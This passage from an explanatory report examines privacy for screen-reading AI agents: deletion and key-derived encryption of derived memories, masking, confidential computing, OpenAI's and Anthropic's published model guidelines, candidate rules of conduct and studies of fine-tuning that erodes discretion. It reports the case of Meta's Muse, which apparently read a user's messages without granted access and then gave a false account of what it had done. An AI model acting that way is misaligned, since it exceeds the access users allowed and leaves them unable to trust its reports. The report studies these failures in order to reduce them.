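The researchers then deleted every summary that had drawn on the original message and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining messages. In the cases tested, the models no longer recovered any codes. The benchmark had a complete record of which messages each summary came from, but an ordinary product may lack one. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deletion as removing the selected content and every message derived from it, and proposes keeping such records to find those messages. But the survey *Graph-Based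 Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether this approach works reliably across different memory systems.

Encryption can make derived facts unreadable without a search for every copy. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, encrypt each memory with its own key and calculate the key of a derived memory from the keys of its sources. In simplified form,

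$$k_d = H(k_{p_1},\dots,k_{p_m},s_d),$$

where $H$ is a function that nobody can practically reverse, $k_{p_1}$ to $k_{p_m}$ are the sources' keys and $s_d$ is a secret value for the new memory. If Saturday's entry draws on the note about the tablets, destroying the key to that note makes the entry unreadable too, including any encrypted copy in a backup. The system counts everything the model had in its input when it wrote a memory as a source, since any of it could have influenced the text.

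The researchers tested the method, Linera, on conversations with planted secrets. They assumed an attacker obtained all the stored files and the current keys after the user asked the system to forget. With memories written by Qwen2.5-7B, the attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion and 67 when each memory had an independent key, but none with Linera. The researchers also adapted mem0, an open-source memory system, and found that its delete function copied a memory's old text into a history table.

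This protection can destroy a great deal of useful memory. If a user deletes a random share $p$ of messages, a memory based on $f$ messages survives with a probability of about

$$(1-p)^f.$$

Summaries of whole sessions often drew on more than a hundred messages, and deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of all derived memories. When the model wrote its notes from only four messages at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8%. In this test, the smaller notes were more private and also produced better answers. The system can rebuild lost memories from the remaining messages, but this takes one more run of the model for each affected session or group of messages.

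Rebuilding could bring back the inference Teresa wanted to delete. Without the note about the tablets, the agent still has records of her hospital visits and the childcare, and it might infer chemotherapy again from less evidence. Ameur and colleagues note that no storage system can remove information that another source repeats, someone has already copied elsewhere, or the model learned in training.

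### Refusing to store some categories

A provider could prohibit its agent from storing anything about health, religion or sexual orientation. For explicit statements, this is safer than deleting them later, because there would be no copies to track down. But unless Teresa could make exceptions, the agent couldn't give her some of the help she wants, such as a reminder to reorder her tablets.

A filter on each new note misses facts that are sensitive only in combination. A second check after the agent merges its notes would be more likely to catch them, since a merged note such as "in chemotherapy until March" is plainly about health. Neither check would stop the agent from making the same inference when it retrieves the separate notes during a task. Both checks also depend on a model recognising the category of information, which was the hardest of the three labels for the models in GUIGuard-Bench.

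### Local models, encryption and sealed servers

Running the whole agent on the user's own computer avoids sending screenshots to a provider. In the CAPED tests, the agent that received the masked screenshots was GUI-Owl-7B, which is about the same size as the model Cen and colleagues used just to decide what to mask. A user whose computer can run such a masking model could probably run this agent instead, keep every screenshot private, and avoid the drop from 66.4% to 55.2% of tasks completed.

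Masking therefore makes sense mainly when the cloud agent is much better than anything the user can run, which is often the case. In a comparison by Cen and colleagues, the best system on the same set of phone tasks used cloud models and completed 84.5% of them. A local agent also leaves the profile exposed to malware and to anyone who seizes the computer, and it can still reveal a diagnosis in a message it sends.

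Encrypting the stored files does not close the gap that the attack on Recall exposed, because the agent has to decrypt its memory to use it. Linera's guarantee protects memories only after the user deletes them, not while they are still in use.

Sealed cloud processing, also known as confidential computing, is intended to protect data while a provider's server is using it. The server decrypts the data only inside a protected part of its hardware, which is meant to keep out even the provider's staff. Before sending anything, the user's device requests a signed fingerprint of the software running on that hardware and compares it with an approved version. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses a similar approach and is designed to keep no user data after it answers a request. An agent with memory needs to keep data between tasks, so the provider would have to store that memory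 encrypted and leave the key with the user.

Sealed processing would prevent the provider's staff from browsing Teresa's screenshots and leave less on the provider's servers for a court to demand. Users still have to trust the hardware's maker and the approved software, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware. The model also reads all the data in unencrypted form, so it can infer an illness, follow an instruction hidden on a web page or include Karin's news in a message, just as it could on an ordinary server.

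A product can combine these measures, since each protects a different stage.

| Measure | Stage it protects | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with a relevance check | Capture, before upload | Private items that the task needs or the program misses; clues that look harmless |
| Asking the user | Capture, before upload | Cases the program doesn't recognise; users who tire of answering |
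| Separate stores | Retrieval | Facts that belong to several areas; tasks that open several stores |
| Audience check | Retrieval, before a message | Inferences made for the owner alone; useful facts that the check blocks |
| Expiry dates | Storage | Faded records that remain; newer summaries that repeat an old fact |
| Tracing derived facts | Deletion | The same fact from another source; copies outside the system |
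| Refusing categories | Writing to memory | Ordinary notes that reveal the category together |
| Local model | Transfer to the provider | Malware, seizure of the computer and the agent's own messages |
| Encryption | Storage | Anything that can read the data while the agent uses it |
| Sealed cloud processing | Processing on the provider's servers | Hardware flaws; whatever the agent infers or sends out |

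## How an agent should treat personal information it comes across

Masking, separate stores and expiry dates can keep much of the information about Teresa's week from an agent. But the model still receives whatever the task requires and anything the software fails to hide, and what happens to that information depends on how the model behaves. Developers try to shape this behavior through training, and some publish documents describing the behavior they want.

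### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI first released its Model Spec in May 2024 and revised it for the seventh time on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The Spec gives its rules five levels of authority. Nothing in a conversation can override a rule at the highest level, Root, but a user can set aside a User-level rule with an explicit instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026).

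A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec, "Consider context carefully", covers how GPT models use earlier conversations, memories, files and tool output, which presumably includes screenshots. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the section's central rule, that GPT "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". GPT should weigh the benefit of using a fact against the risk that it is out of date, misunderstood or unsuitable for the audience. The section explicitly requires contextual integrity. In OpenAI's example, if a user has told GPT that she is pregnant, a message it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this.

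Under other rules in the section, GPT should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, so the chemotherapy entry would need a label marking it as a guess. GPT should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference, and it must not claim without a basis that it has stored, deleted or forgotten something. Under its own instructions, by contrast, Muse must not mention that forgotten facts may remain in the chat. When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, GPT should state its assumption or ask. For instance, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the bank details have changed.

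In a Root-level rule in the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models not to answer requests for private or sensitive information about other people, even if it was available online. A model could give out a mayor's office number but not her personal one. OpenAI did allow models to summarise or translate sensitive text that the user had directly provided, because the user already had it. That exception fits a screen-reading agent poorly, because Teresa can read everything in her inbox but hasn't selected each message for the agent. OpenAI has revised the Spec three times since. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the newest version puts more emphasis on the exposure of private information in explaining what Root rules are for.

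OpenAI added rules for agents in September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compares an agent to a consultant who may act only within the scope of work agreed with the client, and says the agent should limit and disclose side effects. The October 2026 version requires explicit and specific permission for side effects that would harm other people beyond what social norms accept. A permanent file on Karin might count as such a side effect. But OpenAI also moved the rule on side effects from Root to User level, a change that Mowshowitz regrets.

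Anthropic takes a different approach in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as emphasising character and virtue. Anthropic says the constitution offers advice on difficult trade-offs, such as balancing honesty with compassion and the protection of sensitive information. Such advice can help a model in unforeseen situations, but it doesn't settle whether Claude may keep a note about Karin's job. A specific rule would make it easier for Teresa to predict what Claude will do and for an outsider to check whether it complied.

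Both companies acknowledge that their models may fall short of these documents. OpenAI writes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic promises to be open about gaps between Claude's behaviour and the company's intentions, for example in its published reports on its models.

The published accounts of OpenAI's new section mostly describe rules for using and mentioning information. Neither KIberblick nor 日本時事新聞 reports a rule on which pages an agent may open, how long it may keep what it read, or when it may start a file on someone who doesn't use the product. OpenAI's general value of care extends to people who appear in a task, which would include Karin, but it doesn't specify the details. KIberblick advises companies to decide for themselves what belongs in memory and to keep other people's personal data out of it.

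Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers and teaching little about difficult cases. The pregnancy example fits this description, since hardly anyone would want the agent to announce the news. A harder case would be the same user asking the agent to explain to her manager why she can't attend a conference in the month her baby is due.

### Eight candidate rules

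The companies' documents, together with data minimization and contextual integrity, suggest eight rules for a screen-reading agent.

| Rule | Reason | Example from Teresa's week |
|---|---|---|
| Open only what the task needs | Information that the agent never receives can't reach its memory or an intruder | Read Karin's latest messages, not last month's |
| Use incidental information for nothing else | People tolerate the exposure because it serves the task | Don't label Saturday's payment with the drug's name |
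| Do not store it | A harmless fact can become revealing when combined with later ones | Keep no note about the tablets unless Teresa wants a reminder |
| Do not bring it up later unprompted | Someone else may be looking at the screen, and the user may not want to be reminded | Don't mention treatment when she asks for a recipe |
| Do not compile a file on a named person without a legitimate purpose | The person can't correct a file they don't know about | Don't create a page about Karin |
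| Check that a disclosure fits its recipient | The same fact can be proper in one conversation and harmful in another | Tell the school who is coming and when |
| Say truthfully what was seen and kept | Users can't delete or correct something they don't know the agent has | Admit to having read Karin's messages if Teresa asks |
| Ask when the user's wish is unclear | A message can't be unsent, and the user knows her situation better | Ask before giving the school a reason |

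Under the first rule, the agent can't be expected to know what a page contains before opening it, but it can choose which pages to open and stop reading once it has what it needs. On Wednesday, it had to open Karin's chat to write to her, but it didn't need to scroll back to see how her job search was going.

A "legitimate purpose" also needs limits, or any reason would justify keeping personal information. A list of presents Karin might like has a clear purpose and contains only a few facts, and the agent can delete it after her birthday. "Strengthening the relationship" is too broad, because it would justify keeping almost anything for as long as both sisters are alive.

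### Signs of danger

Suppose Tuesday's pharmacy page warns against combining the anti-nausea tablets with another medicine in Teresa's order history. An agent that strictly used only what the task needs, the item and the order button, would place the order and ignore the warning, which few users would want. Mentioning the warning barely affects Teresa's privacy, because the information goes only to her and she can already see the page. The agent could point out the warning, suggest asking the pharmacist and save nothing.

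The right response is harder to judge when someone else is in danger. Suppose the agent sees a message from Karin to Teresa saying that she can't go on. Teresa is part of that conversation, so pointing the message out to her reveals it to nobody new. If the agent wrote to Karin's husband or an emergency service, it would be sharing a confidence based on its reading of one line, and Karin might only have meant her job applications. Leaving the next step to Teresa seems right in most cases. The argument for going further is strongest when the threat is explicit and immediate and Teresa doesn't respond. OpenAI takes a similar approach with users aged 13 to 17. When there is a credible risk, its models should encourage the teenager to involve a parent, another trusted adult or a professional.

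False alarms are a reason to limit such warnings to clear signs of danger. Suppose that one task in 1,000 involves a danger, and that the agent notices 90% of these dangers but also raises an alarm in 2% of the other tasks. In 100,000 tasks, 100 would involve a danger, and the agent would give 90 correct warnings and about 2,000 false ones, so only about 4% of its warnings would be right. Teresa can dismiss a false warning in a few seconds, but if the agent called relatives or ambulances instead, 2,000 unnecessary calls would do real damage.

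The agent also shouldn't go looking for signs that someone is in danger. If it searched every chat for illness or despair, it would have a reason to read everything and would constantly break the first rule.

### Looking into another person

Before meeting someone from a dating app, Teresa might ask her agent to find out about him. She has good reason to check that his name matches his photos and that he works where he says he does, and the agent could check those two things and stop. A fuller search could turn up his address, his divorce, his parents' names and the value of his flat. Each item might be public, but together they would form a profile of him compiled without his knowledge.

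In a similar case in the October 2025 Spec, a user who wants to propose a business partnership to a company called Acme asks for its employees' home addresses, social security numbers and card details. OpenAI treats both a flat refusal and a plan to gather the data as violations. The preferred answer declines to share the private details and offers another way to approach the company. In the case of the date, an agent following this example would find out what Teresa needs to know to be safe and search only for that.

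The time it takes to search for information about people has always helped protect them, so the agent's restraint does more than slow Teresa down, even if she could find the same pages herself. An agent can go through hundreds of pages, where a person might give up after an hour, and then compare them with emails from mutual friends in Teresa's inbox.

Requests about a former partner carry more risk, because the agent can't reliably tell a frightened person from a stalker. Teresa may need her former husband's new address for a custody case. She may also be afraid of him and want to know whether he is nearby, but a stalker would want to know the same about her. If her agent is allowed to work out his daily routine from the children's calendar and the budget spreadsheet, his agent is allowed to do the same to her. A rule that protects both of them would have the agent withhold his location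 and habits, and help her reach a lawyer, the court or a support service instead.

Mowshowitz reports that the new Spec bars GPT from getting around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. An agent that isn't allowed to run a search therefore couldn't hand it to another agent.

### Shared and employer-owned computers

On a family computer, the agent may not know who is typing. Teresa's son could ask on Wednesday evening what is happening tomorrow. If the agent took him for his mother, it might answer that her chemotherapy starts at 11:30, and he would learn of her illness from a calendar summary. The answer "Aunt Karin is picking you up" would tell him what he needs to know. Even if only Teresa uses the agent, he could see the same information in a notification on the screen.

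Separate accounts solve most of this problem, but families often don't use them. Without them, the agent should assume it doesn't know who is reading and reveal sensitive facts only after the user confirms who they are. The rule on truthfulness needs the same limit. Teresa is entitled to a full answer about what the agent read in her session, but other people who use the computer aren't entitled to one just because she is. If she asks what her son looked up last night, he also has a claim to some privacy, which grows stronger as he gets older.

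Suppose Teresa uses an agent that her employer set up on her work laptop, and it sees an email from the hospital. Her employer may count as the agent's developer, whose instructions rank above the user's in OpenAI's system. KIberblick reports that a preference inferred from context can never override an explicit instruction from the same or a higher level. So if her employer told the agent to record every page, Teresa's apparent wish for privacy wouldn't override that instruction.

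The company's ownership of the laptop is a reasonable justification for security checks, such as stopping customer data from leaving the company, but a weak one for a health file, which has nothing to do with protecting the laptop. Teresa also may not be able to read all her private email elsewhere, since employees can't always choose a device freely and a hospital may call or write during working hours. The agent could follow the company's rules for work documents but refuse to summarise an employee's medical messages for a manager. It should also tell Teresa, before she begins, what the company can see.

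### Users who want unprompted help

Some people want an agent to notice things for them. Teresa might tell hers to look out for anything she has forgotten, and she would be pleased if it pointed out a bill on a page it had opened for another reason. OpenAI promotes this kind of help in its description of Dots, which includes a section titled "Dots keep looking for ways to help". Such a request loosens the rules against using incidental information and bringing it up unprompted, but only for facts about Teresa, because she can't loosen them on Karin's behalf.

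The request also doesn't tell the agent which subjects are welcome. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In another example from the Spec, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. GPT would violate the Spec if it ignored the earlier request and ordered the cake without comment, or if it took that request too far and refused. It should ask whether this is a deliberate exception. Similarly, Teresa's agent could ask her once which subjects it may raise. She might allow bills and school dates but not her health.

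In September 2026, Jason Aten, who writes for the business magazine *Inc*, complained that Muse had given him help of this kind using access he had not agreed to. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reports that Aten was exchanging messages about new iPhones with Stephen Robles, his podcast co-host. Moments later, Muse sent Aten a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to prepare research. It also pointed out a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. Aten had not asked for this, and he remembered explicitly refusing Muse access to his messages. According to TechRadar, when he questioned Muse, it gave a false account of what it had done.

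This account comes from one user, Aten, and depends partly on his memory of which permissions he gave. Muse might have got the text another way, such as through phone notifications, but that would hardly matter to someone who believed he had kept the agent out of his messages. The suggestion was sensible, and Aten might have been grateful for it if he had connected his messages for this purpose, so his complaint is about access and honesty rather than the quality of the help. Muse also read the words of two bystanders, Robles and the editor.

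A model can give a false account without trying to deceive, though TechRadar's writer calls this one a lie. If the program doesn't record what the agent opened and give that record to the model, the model can only produce a plausible explanation. A truthful answer about access therefore requires a log as well as an honest model.

### When two rules conflict

The need for a log conflicts with the rule against storing incidental information. An agent that keeps nothing from Wednesday's chat can't later tell Teresa what it read there. The program could record that the agent opened Karin's chat at 2:10 p.m. and read 12 messages, without keeping their text. Even this would sometimes reveal too much, since the name of a cancer clinic's website is sensitive whatever the page contained. The program could store the log on Teresa's own computer and delete it after a few weeks, which would give her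 time to check it.

Using a fact discreetly can also conflict with being open about it. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the new Spec, GPT should work context into its answers silently or naturally when possible. KIberblick reports that GPT must answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly, and that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. Suppose Teresa asks for a restaurant and the agent leaves out every sushi bar, because people in chemotherapy often have to avoid raw fish. Saying nothing keeps her illness off the screen. But if the entry about her treatment is wrong, she will never learn why the list is so short, because she won't think to ask.

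An agent can disclose personal information by asking about it. If it asks Teresa, "Should I tell the school about your chemotherapy?", the diagnosis appears on the screen and in the chat history. Asking "Would you like to give a reason?" gets the same decision from her without naming the illness. However, if the agent asked about everything, she would soon start approving its requests without reading them.

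How people resolve such conflicts depends partly on what they compare the agent to. OpenAI compares it to a consultant, who does only the agreed work, whereas a long-serving private secretary uses everything they know for their employer's benefit. Contextual integrity requires asking what the people who shared the information would accept.

| Situation | Consultant | Private secretary | Contextual integrity |
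|---|---|---|---|
| Teresa asks for a restaurant | Asks about dietary needs | Leaves out the sushi bars without comment | May use the fact for Teresa alone, and explains it to her |
| The agent has read Karin's chat | Logs the visit and discards the text | Keeps whatever may help later | Keeps only what Karin would expect |
| A friend writes to Teresa about a vacancy that would suit Karin | Does not mention Karin | Suggests Karin, perhaps directly to the friend | Suggests it to Teresa, who already knows, but not to the friend |

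The consultant's approach is the best starting point because its mistakes are the easiest to repair. Teresa can give the agent more freedom next week, but she can't take back information the school has already read. This approach does make the agent less useful, as the vacancy shows. The secretary's approach gives Teresa more help but ignores Karin's interests unless Teresa insists otherwise. Contextual integrity handles the vacancy best, but it requires the agent to judge what Karin would accept, and models often judge such things badly.

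### Whether training can teach discretion

Developers can reward a model for respecting such norms. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lan and colleagues first had models reason explicitly about which facts a task called for. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning, giving high scores to messages that included the necessary facts and left out the inappropriate ones. Training on only about 700 invented examples reduced improper disclosures with little loss of task performance, and the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a separate privacy test. By contrast, the privacy prompts in CIMemories mostly made GPT-5 say less overall.

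Other training can undo this discretion. *Privacy Collapse*, published in January 2026, examined the effects of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular job. The researchers created 3,000 requests to an office assistant and wrote two equally effective answers to each. In one set of answers, the assistant decided for itself which emails, files and logs to use, while in the other it asked the user before drawing on information from elsewhere. Neither set contained an improper disclosure.

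They trained copies of six models on each set, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the open-weight Llama 3 8B. The models then took PrivacyLens, which has 493 scenarios. In each, the model sees details about a user and the steps an agent has taken so far, and chooses the appropriate option. The study reports the relative change in accuracy,

$$\Delta_{\text{rel}}=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{before}}},$$

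where $A$ is the share of scenarios the model got right. A fall from 80% to 40% would be a relative drop of 50%. The researchers also trained GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on existing collections of text.

| Training data | Relative drop in privacy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Assistant that used information on its own initiative | 70.2% on average |
| Assistant that asked first | Less than 1.5% |
| Conversations about emotional situations | 24.3% (GPT-4o mini), 20.4% (GPT-4.1 mini) |
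| Customer support conversations | 17.1% (GPT-4o mini), 18.9% (GPT-4.1 mini) |
| School mathematics problems | 1.7% |

The assistants trained to use their own initiative dropped much less on CIMemories, by 15% on average. Training data that contained irrelevant personal details, or code that printed a program's internal values, also weakened discretion. None of these datasets taught the models to reveal secrets. The researchers suggest that the models learned a general habit of using whatever information might help, which carried over to situations where it was inappropriate.

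After training on the emotional or customer support conversations, the models' scores on a test of harmful agent tasks changed by at most 2%, and their scores on a general knowledge test stayed level or improved. A company that checked only those scores would have missed the damage and released the model. Analysis of the models' internal workings showed that fine-tuning had degraded the features related to privacy but left those needed for the task intact.

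The size of the largest drop is uncertain. The paper reports a relative drop of up to 98.1%, but its absolute scores fell from about 90% to between 6% and 12%, a relative drop of 87% to 93%. The models tested are also older than those in current agents, and choosing an option in a test differs from writing a message. Even so, the comparison between the two assistants is strong evidence about the cause, because both received identical requests and solved the task equally well. The comparison also suggests that asking before opening other sources need not make an assistant less effective. It shows that learning to ask preserves an assistant's existing discretion, but not that it improves it.

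This matters most for products like Muse and Dots, whose makers want them to take the initiative. A company that trains an agent to be more proactive should test the agent's discretion again before each release, because a new version may not behave as well as the previous one.

### Rules of conduct or hard limits on access

A rule of conduct works only when the model follows it, whereas a hard limit, such as a permission that the phone's operating system enforces, works even if the model has poor judgement. Even a small chance of misuse in each task adds up over many tasks, as it did over the messages in CIMemories. The fictional figures below give the chance that an agent misuses a private fact at least once in a year of 500 independent tasks.

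| | Fact in view in all 500 tasks | Fact in view in 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse in 1% of those tasks | 99% | 39% |
| Misuse in 0.1% of those tasks | 39% | 5% |

Denying the agent access to a personal fact about Teresa in nine tasks out of ten reduces the risk about as much as making the agent ten times more reliable. Developers can do both, which protects her far better than either measure alone. Limiting access also protects her against malware and planted instructions, which the agent's discretion would not stop.

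But a limit has to be set in advance, before anyone can weigh the competing interests in a particular case. Blocking the agent from all health information would keep Teresa's diagnosis private, but the agent would also miss the warning about her tablets. No permission screen could list every combination of fact, recipient and purpose that might come up in a family's messages. A published rule of conduct can cover unlisted cases and gives users and regulators a standard to hold the company to.

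For Dots, OpenAI describes a separate check before a Dot acts, in addition to the user's choice of apps and Custom Rules. A separate check can catch a mistake that the acting model missed, provided it doesn't share the same blind spots. But it can't prevent the agent from reading something, because the information is already in the model's input by the time the check runs.

Whether the operating system should enforce a rule or the agent should follow it as a rule of conduct depends on whether someone can state the rule without knowing the situation. An operating system can enforce "Don't read my messages", and a user who refuses access shouldn't have to rely on the agent's restraint. "Tell the school only what it needs" requires understanding schools, sisters and illness, so it has to remain a rule of conduct, with Teresa reading the message before the agent sends it.
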